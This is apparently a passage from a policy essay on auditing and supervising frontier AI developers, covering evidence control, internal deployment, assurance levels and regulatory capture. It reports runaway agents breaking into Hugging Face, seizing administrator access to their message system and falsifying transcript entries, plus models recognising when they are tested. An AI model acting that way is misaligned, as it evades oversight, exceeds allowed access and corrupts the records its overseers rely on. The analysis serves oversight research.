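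An evaluator with full editorial control can still miss things if the developer lets it in for only a few days. In the earlier investigation of the Hugging Face attack, the three outside researchers spent a total of six days on OpenAI's premises, according to Mother Jones. They had so much material to review that they delegated much of the analysis to AI agents, whose judgement their report described as significantly worse than that of human researchers.

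### Proposals for reform

Brundage and his co-authors proposed several remedies in January 2026, before any of these arrangements existed. Many of the authors work for organizations that already evaluate AI models or might audit developers in future, including METR, Apollo and Transluce. They would benefit from more demand for audits, but several of their proposals would restrict what they can earn and where they can work.

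The mildest proposal is mandatory disclosure of financial relationships between auditors and developers. It would cost little, and readers of Accenture's future report would learn about the joint business. But disclosure can backfire, as Daylian Cain, George Loewenstein and Don Moore showed in a 2005 experiment. People guessed the value of coins in a jar with help from advisers who had seen it more closely. Some advisers earned more if the guess was too high. When they had to disclose this, they exaggerated even more, and the people they advised didn't discount the advice enough to make up for it. A laboratory experiment is very different from an AI audit, but this one gives some reason to prefer removing a conflict of interest to disclosing it.

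Brundage and colleagues also want cooling-off periods for people who move between developers and auditors, in either direction. An evaluator who hopes to join OpenAI next year has a reason to go easy on it, much as Transluce has a reason not to jeopardize its next visit. OpenAI's November protocols already include conflict disclosures and cooling-off periods. But few people have the necessary skills, and many of them learned those skills at a frontier developer. A two-year ban on every move could leave auditors short of staff who know how such companies work. A reasonable compromise would be longer periods for the people who lead and sign an audit and shorter ones for junior researchers.

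Standard terms of engagement would address the weaknesses of the November agreements more directly. Brundage and colleagues propose them to stop companies from shopping for a favourable auditor. If every evaluator insisted on the same minimum access and publication rights, a developer would gain less by replacing a demanding evaluator with an easier one. The AI Evaluator Forum has published AEF-1, a standard for the minimum conditions evaluators should work under, and Transluce will use it to document its own working conditions. But a voluntary standard works only if evaluators refuse offers that fall below it, and Apollo's experience suggests that refusing is hard when the alternative is no access.

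The paper recommends urgently exploring payment models that make auditors less dependent on the companies they audit, and the Gujarat experiment supports this proposal more than any of the others. Under METR's approach, donors can pay for a few evaluators at two or three companies, but they may not want to pay indefinitely for the yearly audits that Illinois will require. A central fund would solve that problem too, but an organization would have to run it and decide who receives the money, and developers would have good reason to lobby that organization.

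The most ambitious proposal is a body that audits the auditors. It could raise c by repeating some of an auditor's tests, and L by withdrawing accreditation from careless firms. It would also need protection from the industry. Between 2015 and 2017, staff at the accounting firm KPMG obtained confidential lists of the audits that the US Public Company Accounting Oversight Board planned to inspect, partly through people the firm had hired from the board. The advance warning let KPMG tidy up the files on those audits before they were inspected. The firm paid a $50 million penalty in 2019.

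As a smaller first step, AI companies, philanthropists, investors and insurers could fund independent studies of audit quality and publish the results, as Brundage and colleagues suggest. This needs no new law, but the people doing the studies would need access to the evidence behind the audits. The accounting board can inspect an audit firm's working papers. In the summer pilot at OpenAI, the METR and Redwood researchers worked on devices that never left OpenAI's premises, so anyone who wanted to check their work in the same detail would first have had to ask OpenAI for access.

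## When the developer controls the evidence

An evaluator that is free to publish anything can still reach the wrong conclusion, because the developer usually decides what the evaluator sees. The developer normally controls which version of a model the evaluator tests, which records it reads and which employees it questions. The developer also controls how much computing power and time on site the evaluator gets, and whether the evaluator learns about models used only inside the company.

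Any of these can change a result without anybody lying. For example, AI agents tend to achieve more when they can use more computing power on a task. OpenAI's *A shared playbook for trustworthy third party evaluations* (2026) cites hacking tests by the UK AI Security Institute in which a ten times larger computing budget improved performance by up to 59%, and performance was still rising at the largest budget. An evaluator with only the small budget might honestly report that a model failed at an attack, while a criminal with more money could get it to succeed.

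Which version the evaluator tests matters just as much. If an evaluator tests a model in May and the company retrains it in June, the May report may no longer describe the product customers are using.

### Six days inside OpenAI

The outside investigation of the Hugging Face incident shows how these limits work even when a developer is fairly cooperative. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) report in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* that they spent six days on OpenAI's premises over three visits. They agreed on seven questions with OpenAI. OpenAI set the period as 26 June to 13 July, though nearly all the records they read date from 7 July or later. They did not examine whether OpenAI's safeguards worked, how far the agents got into the company's own systems, or how training had produced the behaviour.

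On the first two visits, the researchers worked with about 285 transcripts, or records of an agent's actions and reasoning, which OpenAI had picked by searching for signs of the intrusion. The researchers noted in a draft that the set was incomplete, and OpenAI invited them back and supplied a larger one. They ended up with about 1,300 transcripts, most of them very long, and more than 70,000 messages and files that the agents had exchanged. This reflects well on OpenAI, but without the last invitation, the researchers would have had to publish with less than a quarter of the transcripts they eventually saw.

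The researchers could partly check whether the larger set was complete. They picked 100 messages at random, looked for the agents that had written them, and estimated that the agents in their set had produced well over 95% of the relevant messages. They had to rely on OpenAI's word that it had not redacted the transcripts, though they noticed nothing to contradict it. They also couldn't test the internal research model behind about 95% of the attacking agents, because OpenAI had deactivated it after the incident and said its own researchers couldn't use it either.

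The AI agents that did most of the reading for the researchers used about $400,000 in free computing credits from OpenAI. They produced well over a thousand pages of analysis but often failed to highlight the most important findings. One agent overlooked a large amount of data, and the researchers didn't notice for some time. The agents ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, a model that had taken part in the attack. The researchers saw no sign that it had lied to them about what it read, but they were not confident that they would have noticed if it had.

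OpenAI did not fully control the evidence either. By 19 July its runaway agents had gained administrator access to the system that held their messages, and OpenAI did not copy those messages until 20 July. Wijk and colleagues think the agents probably did not alter the messages, but cannot rule it out. About 7% of the transcripts contained entries that agents had falsified, although every case the researchers found was a small experiment.

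Wijk and colleagues also concede that they worried a harsh report might discourage companies from inviting investigators in future, and that this worry affected some decisions during drafting and redaction. They stand by their conclusions. The report is still good evidence of what the agents did, because it rests on thousands of records that would be very hard to fake consistently. It can't establish whether similar things had happened elsewhere in the company, because that was out of scope. According to The Decoder, METR acknowledges that a full investigation, including of how training led to the behaviour, could take weeks or months.

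### What control of the evidence costs

Bayes' rule, the standard formula for updating a probability in the light of new evidence, shows how much a developer's control can reduce the value of a test. Let U mean that a system is unsafe and S that it is safe. The chance that a system is unsafe even though it passed is:

P(U | pass) = P(pass | U) × P(U) ÷ [P(pass | U) × P(U) + P(pass | S) × P(S)]

The numbers in this example are illustrative. Suppose 20% of systems are unsafe and 95% of safe systems pass a test. Out of 100 systems, 80 are safe, and 76 of those pass. If the evaluator chooses the test and sees everything it needs, perhaps 30% of unsafe systems pass, which is 6 out of 20. In total, 82 systems pass and 6 of them are unsafe, so a pass lowers the probability that a system is unsafe from 20% to about 7%.

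Now suppose the developer chooses which version is tested, which records the evaluator sees and how much time is available, and 80% of unsafe systems pass. Of the 92 systems that pass, 16 are unsafe, so a pass lowers the probability that a system is unsafe only to about 17%. The evaluator may issue the same certificate in both cases, but in the second it provides very little evidence that a system is safe.

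A failed test also becomes less informative. Under the stricter test, 14 of the 18 systems that fail (78%) are unsafe. Under the weaker test, only 4 of the 8 that fail are unsafe, so a developer that disputes a failing result has an even chance of being right.

Customers often can't tell which kind of test took place. A hospital that thinks the two kinds equally likely should estimate the risk after a pass at about 13%. An honest developer that keeps control of the evidence therefore gets less credit than its model deserves, so it has a selfish reason to give up some of that control.

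Test results are less reliable when a model can recognise that it is being tested, whatever its developer intends. OpenAI reports that Apollo Research found signs of such awareness in 52% of samples in one test of GPT-5.5.

### Models that never reach the market

A developer has the most control over evidence about internal deployment, meaning its use of its own models inside the company before or without public release. OpenAI had GPT-4 for about six months before releasing it in 2023. Until outsiders know a model exists, customers can't complain about it, researchers can't probe it and journalists can't write about it.

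Internal models can also be riskier than public ones. *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation* (Kwon and Casper, 2026) points out that developers often run internal models with fewer safeguards and more privileges, such as permission to change the company's code or start training runs. Yet it is often unclear whether the law covers these models.

Under the AI Act, the duties for general-purpose models begin when a provider places a model on the market. The Act's preamble treats a model as on the market if its provider builds it into a system and puts that system into service. Kwon and Casper argue that this covers most models used internally for real work, because a company usually has to connect a model to its tools and data before employees can use it. Apollo Research also thinks the Act covers internal use of complete AI systems, but sees some uncertainty about general-purpose models.

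A Commission official took a different position in October, according to Punto Informatico's *Commissione europea avvia indagine su Anthropic e OpenAI*. The official said that the Commission would not apply the rules during testing, but that the Act would apply once a model escaped and affected the EU market. On this reading, the Act could apply to OpenAI's prototype only after the company's precautions had failed, so it could hardly require providers to assess such risks in advance.

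A court may soon have to settle the matter. Bloomberg's *Anthropic, OpenAI Face Formal EU Probes Over AI Agent Escapes* reports that the Commission plans to open formal proceedings against both companies, possibly in December 2026. Its unnamed sources suggest that the incidents could count as a failure of risk assessment during internal research. This theory avoids the timing problem, but the companies will presumably answer that the Act exempts research. The Commission's spokesperson confirmed only that it had sent requests for information and was assessing the replies.

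Even if a law covers an internal model, the developer largely decides when the model has changed enough to need a new assessment. A company might retrain a model a little every day and give it a new tool every week. Each change might look minor, but by March the model could do far more than it could in January. The quarterly summaries of internal risks that California and New York require may therefore be out of date soon after they arrive. Officials get the summaries without the underlying test data, and Kwon and Casper find no way in either law to check them independently. Both laws require developers to review their risk assessments before using a model "extensively" inside the company, but neither defines "extensively".

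The AI Office has a similar difficulty. Under the Code of Practice, a signatory must send the Office a detailed report on a model's capabilities and tests when placing the model on the market. For a model used only internally, the Office mainly gets the company's general safety framework.

Kwon and Casper describe the underlying problem as circular. A regulator may need to know what a model can do to show that the law covers it, but it can't demand that information until it has shown that the law applies. This is a minor obstacle with OpenAI or Anthropic, which have models on the market, but it would be a serious one with a company that trained powerful models and sold nothing. New York's law helps by requiring large developers to register every two years, although the register identifies only the companies and not their internal models.

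*Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance* (Ball and Ramakrishnan, 2025) proposes that laws should cover large developers as companies rather than particular models or uses. For instance, a law might apply to any company that spends more than a set amount on AI research. Officials would no longer have to argue about whether a prototype was on the market, but they would still have to find out that it existed.

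### Does control of the evidence defeat the law?

A sceptic could conclude from all this that legal powers over frontier developers mean very little. The argument has three premises:

1. An overseer can enforce a rule only by proving that a developer broke it.
2. The proof lies with the developer.
3. The developer can shape that proof without anyone noticing.
4. Therefore, a legal mandate gives an overseer only as much influence as the developer allows.

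California's complaint that OpenAI answered its subpoenas thinly is just what the sceptic would predict. But each premise has exceptions.

The second premise fails when a victim has its own evidence. Hugging Face had records of the attack, so it did not need OpenAI's files to show that somebody had broken in. ECO reports that Virkkunen also knew of incidents at companies other than OpenAI and Anthropic, partly from the press. Hugging Face's chief executive, Clem Delangue, wants the law to make companies publish what their engineers asked agents to do and what the agents did, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI says earlier signals could have prevented the Hugging Face breach*. This would give outsiders more evidence, though the company would still compile it and might have to remove details useful to hackers.

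But victims can't be relied on to notice. Anthropic found its own models' break-ins when it reviewed more than 140,000 test runs, according to Hardwareluxx's *Hugging-Face-Hack*. This suggests that the three affected organizations had either missed the intrusions or not traced them to Anthropic. If a company skips a safety test or runs a dangerous model internally without an accident, there is no victim, so the second premise is close to true for breaches of this kind.

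Hiding a failed safety test may require the silence of the engineers who ran it, the managers who read the result and the lawyers who answered the regulator. The third premise leaves this out by treating a company as a single person. One employee can expose the failure even if hundreds of others accept the concealment. In 2021 Frances Haugen, a Facebook employee, copied thousands of pages of internal documents and gave them to journalists and American regulators.

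California's SB 53 protects AI employees who raise safety concerns, but only if their job includes responsibility for critical safety risks. Kwon and Casper found no equivalent protection in New York's law. SB 53 also requires large developers to give these employees an anonymous internal reporting channel, with monthly updates on what the company is doing about each report. Even with legal protection, an employee has to realise that what she has seen matters and accept a risk to her career. Employees also can't report incidents they haven't noticed, and fewer people will be in a position to notice them if developers hand more of their testing to AI agents.

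Penalties for false answers give developers a reason not to conceal evidence. When Facebook bought WhatsApp in 2014, it told the European Commission that it couldn't reliably match users' accounts on the two services automatically. Two years later, WhatsApp announced changes that made such matching possible. The Commission concluded that Facebook's staff had known in 2014 that it could be done, and fined the company €110 million. But the truth came out because Facebook wanted to use the technology publicly, and a developer that lied about an internal model might never have to reveal the truth.

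The first premise is about how legislatures write laws, and they can write them differently. A company that wants to sell a new medicine in the United States must first show that it is safe and effective. If the company withholds its trial data, the medicine stays off the market, and the regulator doesn't need to prove that it is harmful. Under a similar rule for AI, a developer that withheld evidence would keep its own model off the market. The rule would have to cover internal use as well as sales, because a developer could otherwise keep using a doubtful model internally.

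Legislatures can also drop the need to prove fault. In many legal systems, someone who keeps a tiger must pay for the harm it does, however carefully they caged it. The EU's new Product Liability Directive applies a form of this rule to software that companies put on the market or into service after 9 December 2026. Someone injured by a defective product doesn't have to show that the manufacturer was careless. If the manufacturer disobeys a court order to disclose relevant evidence, the court presumes that the product was defective.

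That presumption directly answers the sceptic's objection, because a developer that hides evidence helps the claimant. But the directive compensates only individuals, so Hugging Face could not use it. Any claimant also has to know whom to sue, and Hugging Face did not know that between 16 and 20 July. Liability also cannot fully deter a developer from risking a disaster that would cost more than the company is worth.

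The sceptic's conclusion is therefore too strong in general, but it is nearly right when an internal model has harmed nobody outside the developer and the law requires the overseer to prove a breach. Much of what frontier AI laws are supposed to prevent fits this description.

### Boeing and Volkswagen

Aircraft makers must already prove that their planes are safe, but Boeing's 737 MAX shows that this requirement is not enough. Boeing could not sell the plane until the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) certified it. The FAA delegated much of the checking to Boeing employees, who had legal authority to act for the agency while Boeing paid their salaries.

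The plane had new software, called MCAS, that could push its nose down in response to a faulty reading from a single sensor. A congressional investigation reported in 2020 that a Boeing pilot in a 2012 simulator test took more than ten seconds to respond to the software and judged the result "catastrophic". Boeing's safety analysis assumed that pilots would respond within four seconds. Some of the Boeing employees who represented the FAA knew of the test, but the FAA itself did not. MCAS contributed to two crashes in 2018 and 2019, which killed 346 people.

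Boeing admitted in 2021 that two of its pilots had deceived the FAA about MCAS, and agreed to pay more than $2.5 billion, mostly in compensation to airlines. A jury later acquitted the only pilot charged. The FAA had the legal power to stop the plane by refusing to certify it, but certified it because the evidence it received made the plane look safer than it was. Congress responded by giving the FAA more control over which of a manufacturer's employees may act on its behalf, and by penalising managers who interfere with them.

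Volkswagen deceived regulators more thoroughly, but outsiders discovered the deception before an accident exposed it. Software in its diesel cars detected official emissions tests and reduced pollution during them. In terms of the Bayes example, dirty cars passed about as often as clean ones, so a pass gave regulators almost no evidence that a car was clean.

Researchers at West Virginia University, working for the nonprofit International Council on Clean Transportation, measured the emissions of diesel cars on ordinary roads. They reported in 2014 that one Volkswagen emitted 15 to 35 times the American limit for nitrogen oxides. Volkswagen blamed technical faults for more than a year. It admitted in September 2015 that it had installed software to cheat on emissions tests, after American regulators made clear that they would not approve its 2016 diesel models until it explained the results.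 The company later acknowledged that about 11 million cars worldwide had the software.

In the Volkswagen case, researchers could get the cars without the company's permission, and regulators could withhold an approval it needed, so its failure to explain itself began to cost it money within months. Neither method would work for an internal AI model. Outsiders can test a public model after release, much as the researchers tested the cars, but they cannot get a prototype from OpenAI without its permission. Internal models are closer to MCAS before the crashes, because the people who know most about them work for the company that makes them.

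### Four levels of assurance

Evaluators could describe how much they relied on the developer, so that readers can tell a thorough audit from a superficial one. Brundage and colleagues propose four AI Assurance Levels for this purpose. At higher levels, auditors see more information and rely less on trust. The table gives the paper's estimates from January 2026.

| Level | What the auditor typically does | What it takes on trust | When feasible | Rough cost |
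|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Limited | Tests one system for a few weeks and reviews selected documents | Most of what the company tells it | Already | $300,000–$600,000 |
| 2. Moderate | Spends months repeating some of the company's tests, reading internal records and interviewing staff | That the areas it samples are typical and the company is not actively deceiving it | Early to mid-2026 | $1 million or more |
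| 3. High | Monitors the company for years, with full access to its models and authority to examine anything | That the monitoring equipment works and at least one auditor is honest and competent | Uncertain, possibly early 2027 | Several million dollars a year |
| 4. Very high | Verifies computing hardware and records continuously, with surprise inspections by several independent teams | Very little | Uncertain, possibly late 2027 | Several million dollars a year |

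A level 1 audit can find a dangerous ability that standard tests bring out. It can't detect a gap between a company's paperwork and its practice, or a model the company doesn't mention. A level 2 audit can catch carelessness and selective reporting in the areas the auditor examines, but it could still miss a second, undisclosed system. Auditors at this level also check that the model they tested is the one customers use.

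Level 3 should detect most concealment, including large secret training runs. Auditors would track the developer's use of computing power, so an unexplained gap could reveal a run the developer had not disclosed. Someone other than the developer would also have to pay the auditors.

Level 4 is meant to rule out deliberate deception, including quite small hidden training runs and secret copies of a model without its safeguards. Brundage and colleagues call this "treaty-grade" because rival countries might need it to check each other's promises about AI. Even then, someone could in theory cheat by using an entirely new method or exploiting an unknown flaw in well-studied encryption.

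The sceptic's third premise therefore still holds at the two levels that Brundage and colleagues considered feasible by mid-2026. They recommend level 2 as a near-term goal for the most advanced companies, and a level 2 audit assumes that the company isn't actively deceiving the auditor. This is a reasonable place to start if most failures come from carelessness, but it would have been little use against Volkswagen, which deliberately cheated on emissions tests.

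The 2026 arrangements are hard to fit into the scheme. METR's placement at Anthropic probably comes closest to level 2, because its staff have broad access to internal tools. Apollo's four months at OpenAI are long enough for level 2 but cover a much narrower subject. The Hugging Face investigators had unusually rich records but spent less time on site than even a level 1 audit normally takes.

The main obstacles to the higher levels are technical, such as proving that a record of computing use is complete, and political, because few companies would volunteer for surprise inspections. Money is a smaller obstacle. A developer with $70 billion in annual revenue takes in about $8 million an hour, which would cover several million dollars of auditing a year.

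### Supervisors inside banks

Bank supervision is the best working example of officials who see inside a company before anything has gone wrong. American supervisors have long stationed examiners inside the largest banks, where they routinely read internal documents and question staff. A single examination can take up to a dozen people six to twelve weeks.

In *The Case for Supervising Frontier AI Developers*, Wills argues that governments should treat frontier developers in a similar way. He defines supervision as strong powers to gather information, combined with discretion over what to do with it. Supervisors can attend meetings, interview employees at every level and ask for data without first opening an investigation. They may respond to a problem with informal advice, or delay a product if the problem is serious.

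Under his proposal, a law would forbid companies to train models above a certain size unless they submitted to supervision. This answers much of the sceptical argument. Officials could inspect a company without first proving a breach, and the law would apply from training onwards, whether or not the company sold the model. Supervisors could learn about new capabilities before the public did and see how a developer was using its own models.

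The AI Office already has some of these powers, but it needs a reason to begin an evaluation. Bank examiners don't need one, and because they are there on ordinary days, they learn what normal looks like. An examiner who had been at OpenAI since March would have been more likely than an inspector who arrived in July to know whether it was strange for agents to leave each other notes on a package server.

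Banks are easier to supervise than AI developers in one respect, because the other party to a transaction has its own records. If a bank claims to have lent €10 million to a shipping company, a supervisor can ask the shipping company. When a developer tests its own model, no second party has matching records. The nearest equivalent is the records that a chip owner keeps when it rents computing power to a developer. A supervisor could use these to detect a large training run, but not to find out what the resulting model can do.

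Wills warns that supervisors could use their discretion arbitrarily. Banks resent that discretion. According to American Affairs, the trade association for the largest American banks complains that more than 5,000 examiners have gone from checking safety to "operational control" of the industry.

Close access does not guarantee action either. When Silicon Valley Bank and other American banks failed in March 2023, the government had to take extraordinary measures to stop the panic from spreading (Tarullo 2026). The Federal Reserve's own review found that supervisors had not fully understood how vulnerable Silicon Valley Bank was and had not pushed hard enough on the problems they did find. The bank had 31 unresolved supervisory warnings when it collapsed, about three times as many as similar banks. The public learned of these warnings only afterwards, because American law keeps supervisors'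 findings confidential.

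## How developers' resources and political weight affect their overseers

An overseer may know about a problem and have the power to act, yet treat a company leniently. One possible reason is regulatory capture, in which an industry steers oversight towards its own interests and away from the public's. Critics accuse AI developers of this, some saying that they are keeping regulation weak and others that they are asking for regulation in order to crush smaller rivals.

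### What counts as capture

The classic account of regulatory capture is *The theory of economic regulation* (1971) by the Chicago economist George Stigler, though the article never used that phrase, as Carrigan and Coglianese point out in *George J. Stigler, “The Theory of Economic Regulation”*. Stigler argued that industries usually obtain the regulation that governs them and are its main beneficiaries. They want subsidies, control over who may enter the market, protection from substitute products, and fixed prices. They often prefer control of entry to cash, because a subsidy attracts new companies that want a share. In the early 1930s, for example, Texas and Louisiana let a truck carry 14,000 pounds if it served one railway station, but only 7,000 if it served two or more and so competed with the railway.

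Industries can win favours from democratic governments because each voter has little at stake. Stigler estimated that America's oil import quotas cost $5 billion a year or more, which was about $25 per American. Few people would campaign over $25 a year, but the oil companies had a strong incentive to.

Stigler inferred the purpose of a law from its effects, so whoever gained from it had probably wanted it. Carpenter and Moss (2014), in *Preventing Regulatory Capture*, think this makes capture far too easy to find, because almost any rule leaves somebody better off. They ask anyone who alleges capture to do three things:

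1. Defend an account of the public interest that evidence or argument could show to be wrong.
2. Show that policy moved away from that interest and towards the industry's.
3. Show that the industry intended this and acted on it, effectively enough to have plausibly caused an appreciable part of the move.

Few accusations meet this standard. Carpenter and Moss think the best American candidate is probably the board that used to license airlines, which admitted no new major carriers in more than 30 years. Even in that case, they find the third point hard to prove.

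The first point is also difficult, because people disagree about what the public interest is. Carpenter has suggested in ProMarket looking for it in the laws a legislature has passed. This works fairly well for the EU AI Office, because Article 55 of the AI Act requires providers to assess and reduce systemic risks, but it works badly for the legislature itself, because the industry may have helped write the law.

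Capture also comes in degrees. Carpenter and Moss call it weak if the public is still better off with the regulation than without it, and strong if the public would be better off scrapping the regulation or replacing it completely. They call capture "corrosive" when an industry gets rules or enforcement loosened. A developer that lobbied the AI Office to stop asking questions would be attempting corrosive capture, unlike Stigler's railways, which wanted more regulation of their competitors.

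Suppose a regulator plans to make developers report accidents within 24 hours, then extends the deadline to a week. If a developer's lobbyist had asked for the extension, that alone would be ordinary lobbying. If the developer had shown that reports written on the first day are usually wrong, the regulator might have been sincerely persuaded. If the regulator had only two people to read the reports, it might have extended the deadline to give them more time, with nobody intending to weaken the rule. The change would be capture if the public needed the earlier warning, the developer knew this, and the regulator gave in to the developer's pressure. The new deadline is the same in every case, so an outsider needs to know how the regulator reached it to tell whether it was capture.

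### Lobbying and election money

For *How Do AI Companies “Fine-Tune” Policy?*, Wei, Ezell and colleagues conducted 17 interviews with AI policy experts in early 2024, before the EU had adopted the AI Act. The experts worked in government, universities, think tanks and a philanthropic foundation, and most were in the United States. The researchers did not approach employees of companies that develop general-purpose models. They asked which channels of industry influence mattered most, and the table lists the most common answers.

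| Channel | How it works | Interviews, out of 17 |
|---|---|---|
| Agenda-setting | Companies steer debate towards some problems and away from others | 15 |
| Advocacy | Lobbyists and executives meet policymakers | 13 |
| Academic capture | Companies fund researchers or lend them computing power | 10 |
| Information management | Companies choose what to disclose about their models | 9 |
| Status | Officials defer to executives' technical or social standing | 7 |
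| Media capture | Companies influence news coverage, which then influences policymakers | 7 |

Most of the experts worried that industry influence would lead to weak regulation or none, but most did not think the industry had captured American AI policy. Only three discussed the use of regulation against competitors, the danger Stigler had emphasized. The number of experts who mentioned a channel of influence is a useful guide to where to look, but it doesn't measure how much that channel changed any policy.

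Later research has been less restrained. In *Big AI's Regulatory Capture*, Birhane, Angius and colleagues (2026) identified 249 instances of capture mechanisms and urged the public to treat the problem as an emergency. The most common mechanisms involved shaping public debate and getting around existing laws. By Carpenter and Moss's standard, each instance is a reason to investigate, and whether it amounts to capture depends on what happened to policy afterwards.

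Spending on lobbying has grown quickly. Infobae's *OpenAI, Anthropic y Nvidia gastaron USD 7,5 millones en lobby en Washington* (2026) reports that Nvidia declared $2.15 million for the third quarter of 2026, Anthropic $2.11 million and OpenAI $1.53 million, all company records. The Project On Government Oversight, a watchdog group, gives a higher total of $7.5 million because the companies use different accounting methods, and calculates that the total rose 61% in a year. *Meta tops Big Tech lobbying as AI labs talk antitrust* (Gold, 2026) reports that the older technology companies still spend more, with Meta alone spending $5.9 million in the same quarter.

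These sums are tiny for the companies. A developer with $70 billion in annual revenue takes in $1.53 million in about 12 minutes, so it could easily spend far more if it thought more lobbying would help. The public filings also show little about what the money was for. According to UA.News' *OpenAI, Anthropic and Nvidia set US lobbying spending records*, the subjects OpenAI listed included cybersecurity assessments of frontier models and mechanisms for overseeing AI safety, but such a list doesn't show whether the company wanted more oversight or less.

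Election spending is easier to interpret because the two main networks of political committees openly disagree about how strict regulation should be. Leading the Future, whose backers include the investor Marc Andreessen and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, favours light federal rules, while Public First wants stricter ones. Anthropic gave $20 million in February to a nonprofit related to Public First, according to WYSU (2026).

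NDTV Profit's *AI Safety Advocates Make Gains After $110 Million Midterm Fight* reports that Leading the Future spent at least $54 million on the 2026 midterm elections and that at least 41 of its 48 congressional candidates won. Public First spent more than $63 million, and 10 of its 17 candidates won. Leading the Future's higher success rate is weak evidence of its influence, because many of its candidates ran in safe seats and would have won anyway.

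Leading the Future spent $8 million opposing Alex Bores, who wrote New York's frontier AI law, in a Democratic primary for Congress. Public First spent $15 million supporting him, but he lost. The spending may still have affected the race. Donors may not get the policy they want even when their candidate wins. Leading the Future spent more than $2 million on advertisements for Byron Donalds, the incoming governor of Florida, who then came out in favour of state AI regulation.

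The more important effect may be on politicians whom neither network has attacked. A legislator who saw $8 million spent against Bores might drop her own bill without any lobbyist contacting her. But voters can frighten legislators too. In NBC's exit poll, two-thirds of voters thought AI would harm society more than help it. *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms* (Sledge, 2026) reports that AI-funded committees had begun to change tactics by late October as they faced a backlash from both parties' voters.

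Opponents of regulation also have the easier task. A federal law generally needs 60 of the 100 votes in the Senate, so 41 senators can block it. Leading the Future wants Congress not to impose heavy duties, so it could lose most of the prominent races and still get much of what it wants.

### Dependence that nobody intended

Overseers have far fewer resources than the companies they oversee. In 2025 the UK AI Security Institute had about £66 million a year, more than 100 technical staff and priority access to public supercomputers. The EU AI Office had more than 125 staff that year, but many of them worked on other parts of the AI Act or on promoting European AI. The Commission was also seeking about €9 million of outside technical help with AI safety. Congress allowed CAISI's predecessor up to $10 million in its first budget, in 2024. The research group Epoch AI estimated that OpenAI spent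 about $7 billion on computing power in 2024, roughly 80 times the British institute's yearly budget. The gap is probably wider now because OpenAI has grown so much since then.

An overseer doesn't have to match a developer's spending, because testing a model costs much less than building one. The British institute could easily afford the $400,000 of computing credits used in the outside investigation of the Hugging Face attack. CAISI's predecessor could have paid for 25 such investigations with its entire first budget, enough for the worst incidents but not for routine checks.

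The investigators depended on OpenAI for those credits. Kevin Frazier, a law professor quoted in Broadband Breakfast's *A Looming ‘Tokenocracy’ Threatens Regulators Ability to Govern AI* (2026), warns of a "tokenocracy", in which only people with enough computing power can do the research that holds developers accountable. Tokens are the units of text that companies charge for when people use their models. A team that will need more credits next year may soften its wording or choose a question less awkward for the company, even if the company never hints that it should.

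Dependence also affects what officials think the problem is. *Law Proofing the Future* (2026) describes how policymakers who recognize their own ignorance turn to the large technology companies for expertise, though these companies have their own interests. An official who has learned about AI risk mostly from developers might worry a great deal about biological weapons and hardly at all about a risk that no developer had raised, and she would have had little chance to find out whether those priorities were right.

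The prospect of future jobs creates a similar pressure, because developers and overseers hire from the same small pool. Suppose an evaluator earns €100,000 a year and thinks she has a 20% chance of later getting a job at a developer that would pay her an extra €400,000 a year for five years. That chance is worth €400,000 to her on average. If a harsh report would halve it, writing the report costs her an expected €200,000, or two years' salary, even if nobody at the developer has ever mentioned a job.

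Studies of other agencies suggest that the hope of a later job in the private sector can make officials either more lenient or tougher. Haris Tabakovic and Thomas Wollmann found in 2018 that American patent examiners granted more patents to the firms that later hired them. Ed deHaan and colleagues found in 2015 that lawyers at the US financial markets regulator who later joined private law firms had tended to pursue tougher cases, perhaps to show off their skill. An AI evaluator could likewise impress a future employer by finding a flaw that others had missed. The risk of leniency is greatest when the evaluator hopes to work for the company she is evaluating.

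None of this is capture in Carpenter and Moss's sense unless the developer intends to weaken oversight. The public can be just as badly off without that intent, but the remedy is different. Punishing a company for lending computers to researchers would reduce their access to computing power. Public funding for computing power and better salaries would do more to make them independent.

### Governments that need the industry

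Governments can also depend on AI companies for money. California attracted $366 billion in AI-related venture capital in 2026, about half of it linked to OpenAI and Anthropic, according to an August report cited by the Los Angeles Times. The money helped turn the state's multibillion-dollar deficit into a surplus, so the state's budget could suffer if either company moved away.

California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, clearly had this in mind in October 2025, when he agreed not to oppose OpenAI's restructuring plan. The concessions he announced included OpenAI's commitment to stay in the state. He sued the company about a year later.

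The lawsuit is strong evidence that financial dependence has not stopped California from enforcing its laws. It is weaker evidence that this dependence hasn't influenced the governor and legislature, who decide what the laws are and have to balance the budget. Bonta is elected separately, and suing an unpopular industry may win him votes. When Governor Newsom vetoed the broader safety bill in 2024, he may have feared for the state's economy or thought the bill was badly designed, and the veto alone doesn't show which.

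A developer that dislikes a state's rules can also ask the federal government to override, or pre-empt, them. A push in Congress to limit state AI laws failed twice in 2025 because of opposition from both parties, NOTUS reports. That December, President Trump ordered the Justice Department to set up a task force to challenge such laws in court. A later, narrower draft from Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan would displace state law only on frontier model safety and catastrophic risk, Broadband Breakfast reports. It would still cover the main subject of California's SB 53.

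Carpenter and Moss give pre-emption as an example of how corrosive capture can happen. In the 1990s and early 2000s, two federal banking agencies stopped states from applying their mortgage laws to certain federally regulated lenders. But overriding state law doesn't always weaken oversight. If Congress replaced SB 53 with a law that let federal officials inspect internal models, the public would probably gain, and developers would have one set of rules to follow. A law that cancelled the duties states impose without replacing them would be much better evidence of capture, especially if developers had lobbied for it. There has been an attempt to change policy, but Congress has so far passed neither kind of law.

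The American government has also pressed the EU over its technology rules. In 2025 it urged the Commission to reject the AI Code of Practice, according to Bloomberg. That December, after the Commission fined X under its law on online platforms, the State Department barred Thierry Breton, a former commissioner who championed that law, from entering the United States. An official deciding whether to fine an American AI developer has reason to expect retaliation.

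There is no public evidence that this pressure has changed a decision about a frontier developer. The Commission's powers over model providers took effect on time in August 2026, and American companies were among the first it questioned. The EU did postpone its rules on "high-risk" uses of AI, such as in hiring, until December 2027. But dozens of European companies had also asked for a delay, and the technical standards were late, so it is hard to tell how much Washington influenced the decision. The Commission still pays attention to American politics. According to a Financial Times report summarized by Uuk, the EU has renewed its push for a global agreement on AI in the hope that the Democrats' victory in both chambers of Congress will make one easier to reach.

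### When developers ask for regulation

OpenAI and Anthropic have both asked for tighter rules on companies like themselves. Anthropic endorsed SB 53 before it passed. OpenAI opposed it but, after the Hugging Face attack, asked California to strengthen it. Both companies have accepted outside audits in principle, and in September 2026 their heads called for the industry to slow down.

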